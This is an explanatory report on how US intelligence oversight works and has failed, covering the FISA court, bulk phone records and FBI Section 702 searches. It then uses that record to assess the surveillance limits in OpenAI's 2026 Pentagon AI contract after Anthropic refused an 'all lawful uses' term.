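# US intelligence oversight as a model for governing classified AI

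## How the United States oversees secret intelligence work

In the United States, judges, members of Congress and officials inside the agencies supervise secret intelligence work. The main parts of this oversight system are a special court, a presidential order, inspectors general and two congressional committees. Now that military and intelligence agencies use AI in classified settings, some lawyers and policy researchers want to extend the system to cover it, while others see the system's record as a warning.

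Oversight of ordinary government depends on the public learning what agencies do. A newspaper reports an agency's actions, voters object, and people the agency harmed can sue. Secrecy prevents most of this, since a person who does not know that an agency is reading her email cannot sue over it. The United States therefore relies on a small number of people with security clearances to oversee secret work on the public's behalf. How well this works depends on what prompts them to look, how much they see and whether they can stop an activity they object to.

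Congress showed little interest in overseeing intelligence agencies before the 1970s. It generally trusted them to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. That changed after press reports in 1974 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The Senate and House each set up an investigation, with Senator Frank Church leading the Senate's. In 1975 and 1976, the Church Committee documented that the CIA had opened Americans' mail, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of telegrams, and that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had tried to discredit Martin Luther King Jr. Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees, the Senate's in 1976 and the House's in 1977. It then passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance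 Act of 1978 (FISA), which created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Presidents also wrote their own rules, which led to Executive Order 12333 in 1981.

### The FISA court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, has eleven federal judges, whom the chief justice selects. It acts when the government files a request, and it usually hears only the government's side.

To wiretap a particular target from inside the United States, the government traditionally needs a court order for that specific target. The U.S. Code requires an application with a sworn statement of the facts and the attorney general's approval. Under the Code's *Issuance of order*, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power (such as a government or a terrorist group) or an agent of one, and that such a power or agent is using, or is about to use, the phone line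 or account in question. An ordinary criminal wiretap instead requires probable cause of a crime.

US persons, chiefly citizens and lawful permanent residents, get extra protection. The judge may not treat a US person as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech. The judge also checks the agency's minimization procedures, which limit what it may keep and share about US persons. An order lasts at most 90 days if it targets a US person, and up to a year if it targets a foreign power or a foreigner working for one. The judge may later review how the agency handled US persons' information. Surveillance cannot begin without the judge's approval except in an emergency, when the attorney general can start it first but must tell a judge at once and apply for an order within seven days.

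FISA Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, gives the court a different job. It grew out of a temporary 2007 law that, according to the Congressional Research Service, let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify surveillance of people abroad without an individual court order. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the same two officials authorize, for up to a year at a time, the targeting of foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad. They can also compel American communications companies to help. They send the court a certification and three sets of rules, which cover choosing targets, minimization and searching the collected data. The court has 30 days to decide whether the certification is complete and whether the rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable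 searches.

It does not approve the targets. There are hundreds of thousands of them a year, by the count that McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, gives, and eleven judges could hardly go through them one by one. (The authority lapsed in June 2026, but, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains, collection continues under a yearly approval from March.)

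Agencies may not use FISA Section 702 to target an American, or to target a foreigner in order to reach a particular person in the United States. But they do collect what Americans write to foreign targets, which is called incidental collection. The FBI can then search the data it holds for an American's name. Such a search ordinarily requires a written justification and approval from a supervisor or FBI lawyer, but not from a judge.

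The court's power to stop a FISA Section 702 program is also weaker than its power over a single wiretap. If the judges find the rules deficient, the government can choose to fix them within 30 days or stop the collection. If the government appeals, collection can continue at least until the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review decides whether the correction must take effect during the appeal, a decision it has 60 days to make. The FISA court has no investigators, and it learns about compliance largely from the government, including from an assessment that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence must send it at least every six months.

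The court approves the overwhelming majority of requests, and some members of Congress call it a rubber stamp. The approval rate is weak evidence for that, because it doesn't show outsiders how much the judges demanded before approving a request. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told The Record in *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency* that the government customarily submits drafts first and learns informally what the judges might accept. Problems can therefore be resolved before the government files a formal application. Since 2025, about two dozen congressional leaders, or staff they designate, have been able to watch hearings. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, expected more from a separate rule that sends transcripts to the relevant committees.

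### Executive Order 12333

Much American surveillance takes place abroad, outside FISA and without court approval. Executive Order 12333 sets the basic rules for it, and a president can amend or revoke that order without Congress.

The Department of Defense's text of *Executive Order 12333*, which includes amendments from 2008, allows an intelligence agency to collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that its head, or the head of its parent department, has written and the attorney general has approved. The permitted categories are broad and include publicly available information, foreign intelligence, and incidentally obtained information that may point to a crime. Inside the United States or against US persons abroad, agencies must use the least intrusive technique feasible. If a technique used in either setting would need a warrant in a criminal case, the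 attorney general must also find probable cause that it is directed against a foreign power or its agent, and must follow FISA where FISA applies.

The attorney general does some of what a judge would do, but serves in the same administration as the agencies. The attorney general can refuse to approve a procedure, but the strength of this check depends on who holds the office. Agency heads must report activities they have reason to believe are unlawful to the Intelligence Oversight Board, a presidential advisory body, and new procedures go to the congressional intelligence committees. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Its general wording also leaves room for disagreement about what agencies may do with AI.

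### Inspectors general

An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress. The CIA did not have an independent inspector general until 1989. The Congressional Research Service traces the change to the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. The scandal convinced Congress that the agency would not police itself. The president appoints the CIA's inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation. The inspector general must keep the intelligence committees informed of significant problems and report to them twice a year.

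Inspectors general can begin a review in response to a complaint, at the request of Congress or on their own initiative, so they depend less than any other overseer on someone else's filings. They also have the most access to information. Executive Order 12333 requires agency heads to give them whatever information their duties require. Under FISA Section 702, they may review compliance with the court-approved rules, and they must review certain matters, such as how many targets were later found to be in the United States.

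Inspectors general cannot order a program to stop. They make recommendations, and the agency head decides whether to follow them. The CIA director can forbid an audit or investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days. The president can remove an inspector general after giving Congress notice and reasons.

Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee or contractor with classified information about an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, takes it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The inspector general sends credible complaints to the agency head, who has seven days to pass them to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward a complaint, the employee can approach the committees directly, but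 must first notify the agency head and follow instructions on how to contact them securely.

Whistleblower complaints reach the congressional intelligence committees through the agency head, who is the weak point in the process. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine both urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence, on advice from Justice Department lawyers, did not forward it within the seven days set by statute. The committees learned that the complaint existed because the inspector general wrote to them himself.

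The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an executive-branch board with access to classified information, reviews counterterrorism programs for their effects on privacy and civil liberties. It can publish findings and recommend changes, but it cannot halt a program.

### The intelligence committees

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence are the only overseers discussed here that are outside both the executive branch and the courts. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, and to report illegal activity promptly. So the committees' review usually starts when someone in the executive branch informs them of an activity, although they can also demand documents and hold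 hearings.

How much agencies must tell the congressional intelligence committees has been disputed from the beginning. The Cipher Brief's *How We Got SSCI with a Little Help from CIA* recounts that a draft of the 1976 resolution creating the Senate committee covered "all" intelligence activities. Senate staff agreed to strike the word after CIA officials objected that no director would know of all of them. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* now requires agency heads to report "all" such activities, but only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Under another provision, the law does not authorize agencies to withhold information from the committees on the ground that sharing it with them would be an unauthorized disclosure. Both sides can therefore cite the law when an agency wants to delay or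 trim a report and a committee wants the rest.

The committees' strongest power is over money. Agencies can generally spend only on intelligence activities that Congress has specifically authorized, and they may not spend on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. This power can end a program, but it is slow, because authorization comes in yearly bills, and the intelligence committees share control of the money with the appropriations committees.

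Secrecy also limits congressional overseers in other ways. A 2004 Senate resolution provided for one designated staff member for each senator on the committee, which is little support for such a technical field, and access to the most sensitive matters can be much more restricted. Some notifications are oral briefings "without any written record or notetaking", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). Members who dislike what they hear cannot simply tell the public, and the Senate committee needs the full Senate's agreement to disclose classified information over the president's objection.

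### Covert action

Congress wrote its most detailed rules for covert action, meaning activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. Spying to gather information does not count, nor does traditional military activity. Cyber operations can. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. 3093) sets out the sequence:

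1. The president determines that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. This determination is the covert action finding. It must be in writing. In an emergency the president can decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.
2. The finding names every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and states whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will do so. It cannot approve an action after the fact, apart from that emergency rule, and it cannot authorize a breach of the Constitution or of any statute.
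3. The president reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible and before the action starts.
4. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the Gang of Eight: the four party leaders in Congress and the top two members of each intelligence committee. The president must give them written reasons and give the other committee members a general description. Within 180 days the president must either open the finding to the full committees or justify the restriction again.
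5. If the president gives no advance notice at all, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute sets no number of days.
6. Significant changes to the action require written notice too, for example if they carry a serious risk of loss of life.

No agency may spend money on a covert action without a presidential finding. But Congress has no veto, and the law expressly allows an action to start without the committees' approval. Members can object in private, and Congress can refuse further money, but the action may be over by then. The procedure does create a signed record of who decided what, which makes it hard for a president to claim later that he did not know about the action.

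### One email, three routes

Suppose American officials suspect an engineer in Istanbul of working for a foreign intelligence service. The engineer uses an American webmail account to email a friend in Ohio, who is a US citizen and is not suspected of anything.

For an individual FISA order, the attorney general approves an application about the engineer. A FISA court judge then decides whether there is probable cause that the engineer is a foreign agent and that a foreign agent is using the account. If so, the webmail company hands over the email. The same judge may later review how the agency handled what it learned about the friend.

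Under FISA Section 702, an intelligence analyst selects which account to monitor. The target must be a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad, and the collection must seek foreign intelligence, but the target need not be an agent of a foreign power. Judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approve the rules for choosing targets, perhaps months earlier, and never see the target's name. Afterwards, the Justice Department and the director of national intelligence assess compliance every six months and send their assessments to the court and the congressional intelligence committees. Inspectors general can also investigate. If the target's emails reach the FBI's files, an agent may be able to search for a correspondent by name with a supervisor's approval.

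The NSA could also copy the email from a cable outside the United States, under Executive Order 12333. The agency chooses the target itself, following procedures that the attorney general has approved. No judge sees the engineer's name, the procedures or the results. The agency's own lawyers, compliance staff and inspector general review the collection, as can the intelligence committees if they know to ask. The friend in Ohio will probably never learn which of the three routes the government used, even though the emails are the same in each case.

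## Two surveillance programs that tested the overseers

The same overseers handled two surveillance programs with quite different results. From 2006 the FISA court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and the public learned of it only in 2013, from a leak. Under the second program, FISA Section 702, the FBI improperly searched for Americans' communications hundreds of thousands of times. The court ruled against the FBI, the government published many of the details, and Congress changed the law.

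### How the court approved bulk phone records

The NSA began collecting the phone records after the September 11 attacks, on the president's authority alone. They showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. On May 24, 2006, the FISA court approved the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law from 2001. The program returned to the court for renewal about every 90 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, describes dozens of approvals by many judges.

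Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant" to an authorized terrorism investigation. The government argued that everyone's phone records met this standard, not just those of suspects and their contacts, because a tiny part of the whole collection was relevant. The FBI had open investigations of al-Qaeda and other groups, and the phone companies had records of their members' calls, but nobody could tell in advance which records those were. When analysts learned of a suspicious number, they wanted to trace its calls over several years, and the government said they could do so quickly only if the NSA already held everyone's records.

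The government was open with the judges about how many people this covered. An order of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) quotes the government's application, which acknowledged that the records would include calls by Americans "who are not the subject of any FBI investigation". It is hard to see a limit to this reading of "relevant", since the same reasoning could make everyone's bank records relevant too. Yet the court issued no opinion explaining why it accepted that reading until August 2013, after the leak.

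The court did limit how analysts could use the records. They could search the database for a number only if they had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to a terrorist group. They could then follow calls three steps out from that number, to its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. Most Americans' privacy therefore depended on the NSA following the suspicion rule.

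The NSA did not follow the rule. Every day its system compared new phone records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts. On January 15, 2009, the list held 17,835 numbers, but only 1,935 of them, about 11%, had met the standard, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2009 order. These comparisons had gone on since the court first approved the program. They contradicted what officials had sworn to the court, according to the Clearinghouse's summary of *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*. The Department of Justice (2009) conceded that the NSA's descriptions of the alert list "were inaccurate".

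Justice Department lawyers had noticed and reported the problem. Judge Reggie Walton demanded to know who had known about it, and in March he barred the NSA from searching the database without the court's approval for each number, except to counter an imminent threat to life. He wrote that the privacy safeguards had "never functioned effectively". The restriction lasted until September, but the NSA kept collecting the records throughout, and the judges did not reconsider whether Section 215 allowed them to approve bulk collection.

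### What Congress and the inspectors general knew

The executive branch told the intelligence and judiciary committees about the program. Before Congress voted to renew Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, officials prepared a short classified paper for all members to read in a secure room. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not tell the rest of the House that they could read it. As a result, many members voted to renew the law without knowing how the government used it.

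Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate committee, knew about the program and objected to it. In May 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules kept him from telling them what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's staff had sent Clapper the question a day earlier, and afterwards they invited him to correct his answer, but he declined. In June, after the leak, he apologized and called the answer "clearly erroneous".

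Other committee members had received the same briefings and could tell the answer was wrong, but none corrected it in public. The rules made that difficult, and most of the committee also supported the program and had little reason to try.

The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the post-September 11 surveillance until August 2002, about ten months after it started. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review it. Their public report, released in July 2009, referred to the parts that the government had not acknowledged only as "Other Intelligence Activities", so readers could not tell that these included collecting the phone records of people under no suspicion.

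### The leak and the two-sided review that followed

On June 5, 2013, The Guardian published a FISA court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records every day. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had supplied the order. Bodies that had no part in approving the program could now examine it knowing the facts.

In January 2014 PCLOB, the privacy board, concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The majority found that the NSA collected the records without connecting them to any specific investigation, and in such quantities that the word "relevant" no longer limited what it could collect. It also found that the statute let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records, and did not allow the government to make companies supply new records daily. The two dissenters considered the government's reading reasonable and wanted to keep the program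 with more safeguards.

The board also had access to the classified cases that officials cited in the program's defense. It found no instance in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In one case the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a terrorist group in Somalia, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him without them. For seven years the judges had approved the collection, relying on the government's claim that it was necessary.

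The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was able to sue because it was a Verizon customer and the leaked order showed that the government had its records. Months earlier, the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to FISA Section 702 because the people who brought it could not prove that anyone had monitored them. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court ruled that bulk collection went beyond what Section 215 allowed. The judges rejected the government's argument that Congress had endorsed its interpretation by renewing the law, because the public and many legislators had never seen that interpretation. They did not decide whether the program violated the Constitution.

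The FISA court might have ruled the same way even if it had heard an opponent. The trial judge in the ACLU's case heard both sides and still found for the government. But the lawsuit led to an appeal. The phone companies could have challenged their orders in the FISA court, but none had done so before the leak, and the government had no reason to appeal decisions it had won.

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a month after the ruling. It ended bulk collection under Section 215, left the records with the phone companies, and required the government to request them using a specific term, such as a phone number. It also required the FISA court to appoint an outside expert (an amicus) when a case raises a novel or significant legal question, unless the judges find this inappropriate, and required the government to review the court's major opinions for release. The amicus and release provisions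 respond directly to the secret reading of "relevant". The amicus provision is weak because the judges decide when to appoint an amicus, and an amicus who loses cannot appeal.

### The FBI's searches under FISA Section 702

In a serious test of the new arrangements, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) found that the FBI's rules for searching FISA Section 702 data, as carried out, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI had kept no proper record of which searches concerned US persons. Against its lawyers' advice, it had once searched for more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its own buildings and systems. Outside experts argued against the government, which appealed and lost on record-keeping in 2019. The FBI then rewrote its procedures.

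In 2020 the court found more improper searches but concluded that they did not undermine its approval, and it ordered extra reporting, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Documents Related to the 2020 FISA Section 702 Certifications*. An opinion from April 2022, which the government released a year later, put the number of improper uses at more than 278,000. The people affected included crime victims, suspects in the January 6 riot and people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd (McBrien 2023). According to a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, one analyst ran 23,132 searches for signs of foreign influence without any indication that he would find some. Another searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, though only eight of the identifiers had a sufficient foreign connection.

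The total overstates the number of bad decisions, because the FBI could run thousands of searches at once and each search counted separately. The Anchorage Daily News reported in *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) that FBI officials blamed a misunderstanding with Justice Department lawyers about the rules and said they had already fixed it. The privacy group EPIC noted in *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) that the court approved the revised procedures.

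In April 2024 Congress wrote many of the FBI's fixes into law. Agents must now opt in to include FISA Section 702 data in a search, and the Justice Department must audit every FBI search for a US person within 180 days. Congress also banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. The FBI used 119,383 US-person search terms in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024, and 7,413 in 2025, according to ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

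Accuracy seems to have improved as well. In its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court compared reviews of FBI searches over two years. The share of searches that broke the standard was 1.8% in the reviews it summarized in April 2023, 4.2% a year later, 1.1% in September 2024 and 0.9% in March 2025. One field office still broke it in 46 of 396 searches. The audits Congress ordered found 31 failures among 4,732 searches.

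These figures leave out an unknown number of searches. An FBI system let agents filter messages by "participant", using a menu of people who had been in touch with a foreign target. Nobody counted this as a search. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that using the filter was a search, and that the department lacked the historical data to check whether agents had followed the rules. The FBI switched the tool off. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the reported decline for 2024 therefore rests on incomplete data. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a more innocent explanation, that officials had regarded the filter as a way to narrow existing results and changed the rules once lawyers disagreed. Both accounts fit the evidence. But the drop from 2022 to 2023 came before the 2024 law, and it is too large to dismiss without evidence that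 agents moved tens of thousands of searches to the filter.

The same problem came up again in March 2026. The court renewed its approval for a year, but the judge objected to tools that agencies had built for processing messages, according to a New York Times report cited by The American Prospect (2026). The Brennan Center says the press reports describe a second FBI filter and similar tools at the NSA and CIA. The opinion remains secret. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish it by May 15, and the administration refused. Wyden (2026) told his colleagues that the opinion described "serious abuses". As in his exchange with Clapper thirteen years earlier, he could only hint at the details in public, and he could set them out only in a classified letter for colleagues to read in a secure room.

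### The lapse of June 2026

On June 11, 2026, the House rejected a short extension of FISA Section 702 by 218 votes to 198. Some members wanted the FBI to need a warrant before it searched Section 702 data for Americans. But President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence united the Democrats against the extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, compared giving Pulte this power to putting a machine gun "in the hand of a 5-year-old". The law's safeguards had not changed, but even some of its strongest supporters evidently did not trust them to hold under a director they considered unfit.

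The authority ended the next day, and collection continued under the March approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), companies must still follow the instructions they already have, they remain protected from lawsuits, and the court keeps its oversight. Himes was less sure and noted that nobody had tested this in court. The current approval runs until March 17, 2027.

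After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 606 targets under individual orders in 2025, compared with 349,823 under FISA Section 702. In June, however, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order could leave the program with less court supervision than it had before Congress let the law lapse.

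Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that by November the leading Democrats on both intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress arrived. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, saw this as an attempt to act before the arrival of a Democratic majority that would probably reform the law. More than 25 civil society groups objected to renewal without a proper debate and asked for a warrant requirement. In early December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described the matter as unsettled.

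The courts also disagree about whether the FBI needs a warrant for these searches. The FISA court weighs the privacy safeguards of the whole program and does not require each search to pass a separate constitutional test. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal trial judge in New York examined particular searches and found that the FBI should have had a warrant.

### Whether the court is a rubber stamp

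From 1979 through 2012, the FISA court turned down 11 of about 33,900 applications. Critics cite this as proof that the court is a rubber stamp, while defenders reply that the count leaves out the informal review of drafts. Judge Walton tracked the process for three months in 2013 and told senators that about 24% of matters had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. He also noted that ordinary courts had refused five of 13,593 criminal wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012, which is about the same rate as the FISA court's.

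The defenders have the stronger argument about approval rates, because the judges do sometimes reject government requests. ODNI reports that in January 2025 they rejected an application to use a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause. In February they rejected a plan to use FISA Section 702 against drug traffickers because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. They approved the plan in April, after the government rewrote the rules.

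The court deserves less credit for finding violations than for correcting them. Justice Department lawyers found the violations involving the alert list and the FBI's filter, and the alert list had been in use for years by then. Careful review of an application also does little good if the facts in it are wrong. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The department's lawyers had reviewed all four applications and the court had approved them, but discovering the problem required access to the FBI's files.

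The judges already knew that the NSA was collecting the records of people under no suspicion, so more information would not have corrected their reading of "relevant". A lawyer arguing against the government and an appeal could have exposed this legal failure earlier. So could a published opinion, which need not have revealed how the NSA's system worked.

Some of the violations came from software that the agencies did not fully understand. In 2009 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the phone-records system. The court's 2025 opinion describes how a coding error in a 2020 update stopped an FBI system from deleting old messages. The FBI wrongly kept some 72 million items, and its staff opened 130,514 of them after the deletion date. When the NSA moved its compliance reporting to a new system in 2024, late notices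 to its overseers rose from 63 in three months to 889 in the next three. Legal experts could not have prevented these errors by drafting better rules, because the software itself needed testing.

Overseers also sometimes knew enough to act and chose not to. The committees accepted bulk collection for years, and the court kept renewing its approval of the FBI's searches while the violations continued. The court could have ended the FBI's access to the data, but judges are reluctant to do that when officials call a program vital. The executive branch can also weaken its overseers. PCLOB, an oversight board, produced the most thorough public review of the phone-records program. Sen. Ron Wyden's office noted in 2026 that the board had one member left after President Trump fired others.

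## Surveillance law as a limit on classified AI in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its contract relies heavily on existing surveillance law to protect Americans. A rival, Anthropic, had refused to accept the law as the only limit, and the government banned its products.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable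 for autonomous warfare, and argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

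Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute argued more carefully that a company may decline the government's business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". The objection is serious because voters cannot remove a technology executive. But it depends on someone outside the executive branch being able to check what "lawful" means. In the phone-records program, nobody outside a small, secret group could check the meaning of "relevant" for seven years.

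### What the February clause adds

OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two prohibitions and adds one on high-stakes automated decisions. (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes". When the Pentagon handles private information in intelligence work, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The contract also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

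These authorities protect Americans unevenly. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for seven days of a person's phone location records. But the Defense Intelligence Agency calls that decision "narrow" and says it does not address data purchases, according to *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology in support of Anthropic. The National Security Act sets rules for covert action and for informing the intelligence committees, so it mostly determines who hears about an activity. FISA involves a court in wiretaps and similar collection, but the Pentagon maintains that the law does not cover purchases from data brokers.

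Executive Order 12333 permits much of the surveillance critics fear. The collection it allows abroad includes Americans' messages, because these often pass through or are stored on computers overseas. The Pentagon directives are also loose. A 2016 manual lets intelligence staff collect "publicly available" information about US persons, which it defines to include anything the public can buy, if they reasonably believe it necessary for their work.

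Most of the February clause therefore commits the Pentagon to rules that already bound it. OpenAI gains a contractual right to object, and to terminate the agreement if the Pentagon breaks those rules.

### The wording added on March 2

After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to the Pentagon for stronger language. The two sides had agreed on the new text but not formally signed it when Axios reported it. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using commercial data about them.

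The mention of commercial data improves on the February text, which covered only "private information". As Axios noted, that wording would have left out the location, browsing and financial records that brokers sell. Agencies buy such records without a warrant. According to the ACLU and CDT, the DIA acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. The NSA has bought records that can reveal which websites a person visits.

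OpenAI may not have understood this practice when it made the deal. An X user asked Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the contract let the Pentagon analyze commercial data at scale. She replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* pointed out that a declassified 2022 intelligence report describes the Pentagon and other agencies doing this kind of analysis. OpenAI also says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, but that offers little reassurance if the Pentagon does not count buying and analyzing millions of Americans' records as surveillance.

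Laperruque (2026) argues in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a large gap. An agency that buys a worldwide dataset to look for foreigners can call its collection of Americans' data incidental. He gives the example of a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, whose location data US Special Operations Command bought. If only 1% of the users were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

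The government has also long argued that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The new text mentions the "use" of commercial data, which suggests that the ban could cover such searches too. But it applies only if the use amounts to tracking, surveillance or monitoring, and the published excerpts define none of these terms. It is even less clear whether the Pentagon could use the system to search for Americans in data collected under FISA Section 702. Anthropic's terms might not have prevented that either. The ACLU and CDT cite a New York Times report suggesting that the company had not objected to the use of its tools on FISA data.

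OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the system without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction, given the NSA's powers and history. But the promise is not in the contract language OpenAI published. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract at all. Even a binding exclusion might not stop NSA staff on a joint task force from using the system, or from asking another military unit to run a search for them. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards.

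### Why AI raises the stakes

These legal gaps existed before modern AI, but exploiting them took a lot of work. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, Guariglia (2026) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that following one person meant assigning people to do it, and that this need for staff protected nearly everyone else.

If an agency buys location data for thousands of phones without names attached, an AI system can match the phones to names much faster than an analyst could, then add browsing records and social media posts. Guariglia describes how a model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from visits to the mosque's website, reactions to its posts and the location of the person's phone during services. The agency may have obtained all of these records lawfully, and rules about collection do little to restrict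 the sensitive conclusions drawn from them.

The conclusion can also be wrong. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested after face recognition software misidentified them. Those people learned of the mistake, but someone whom a classified system wrongly flags may never find out.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI says the Pentagon must meet current standards even if a future administration loosens the rules, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samir Jain of CDT disagreed, saying that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent changes to the policies it cites. The published text partly supports Jain, since it specifies the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive but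 no version of the surveillance authorities. Unpublished clauses may specify one.

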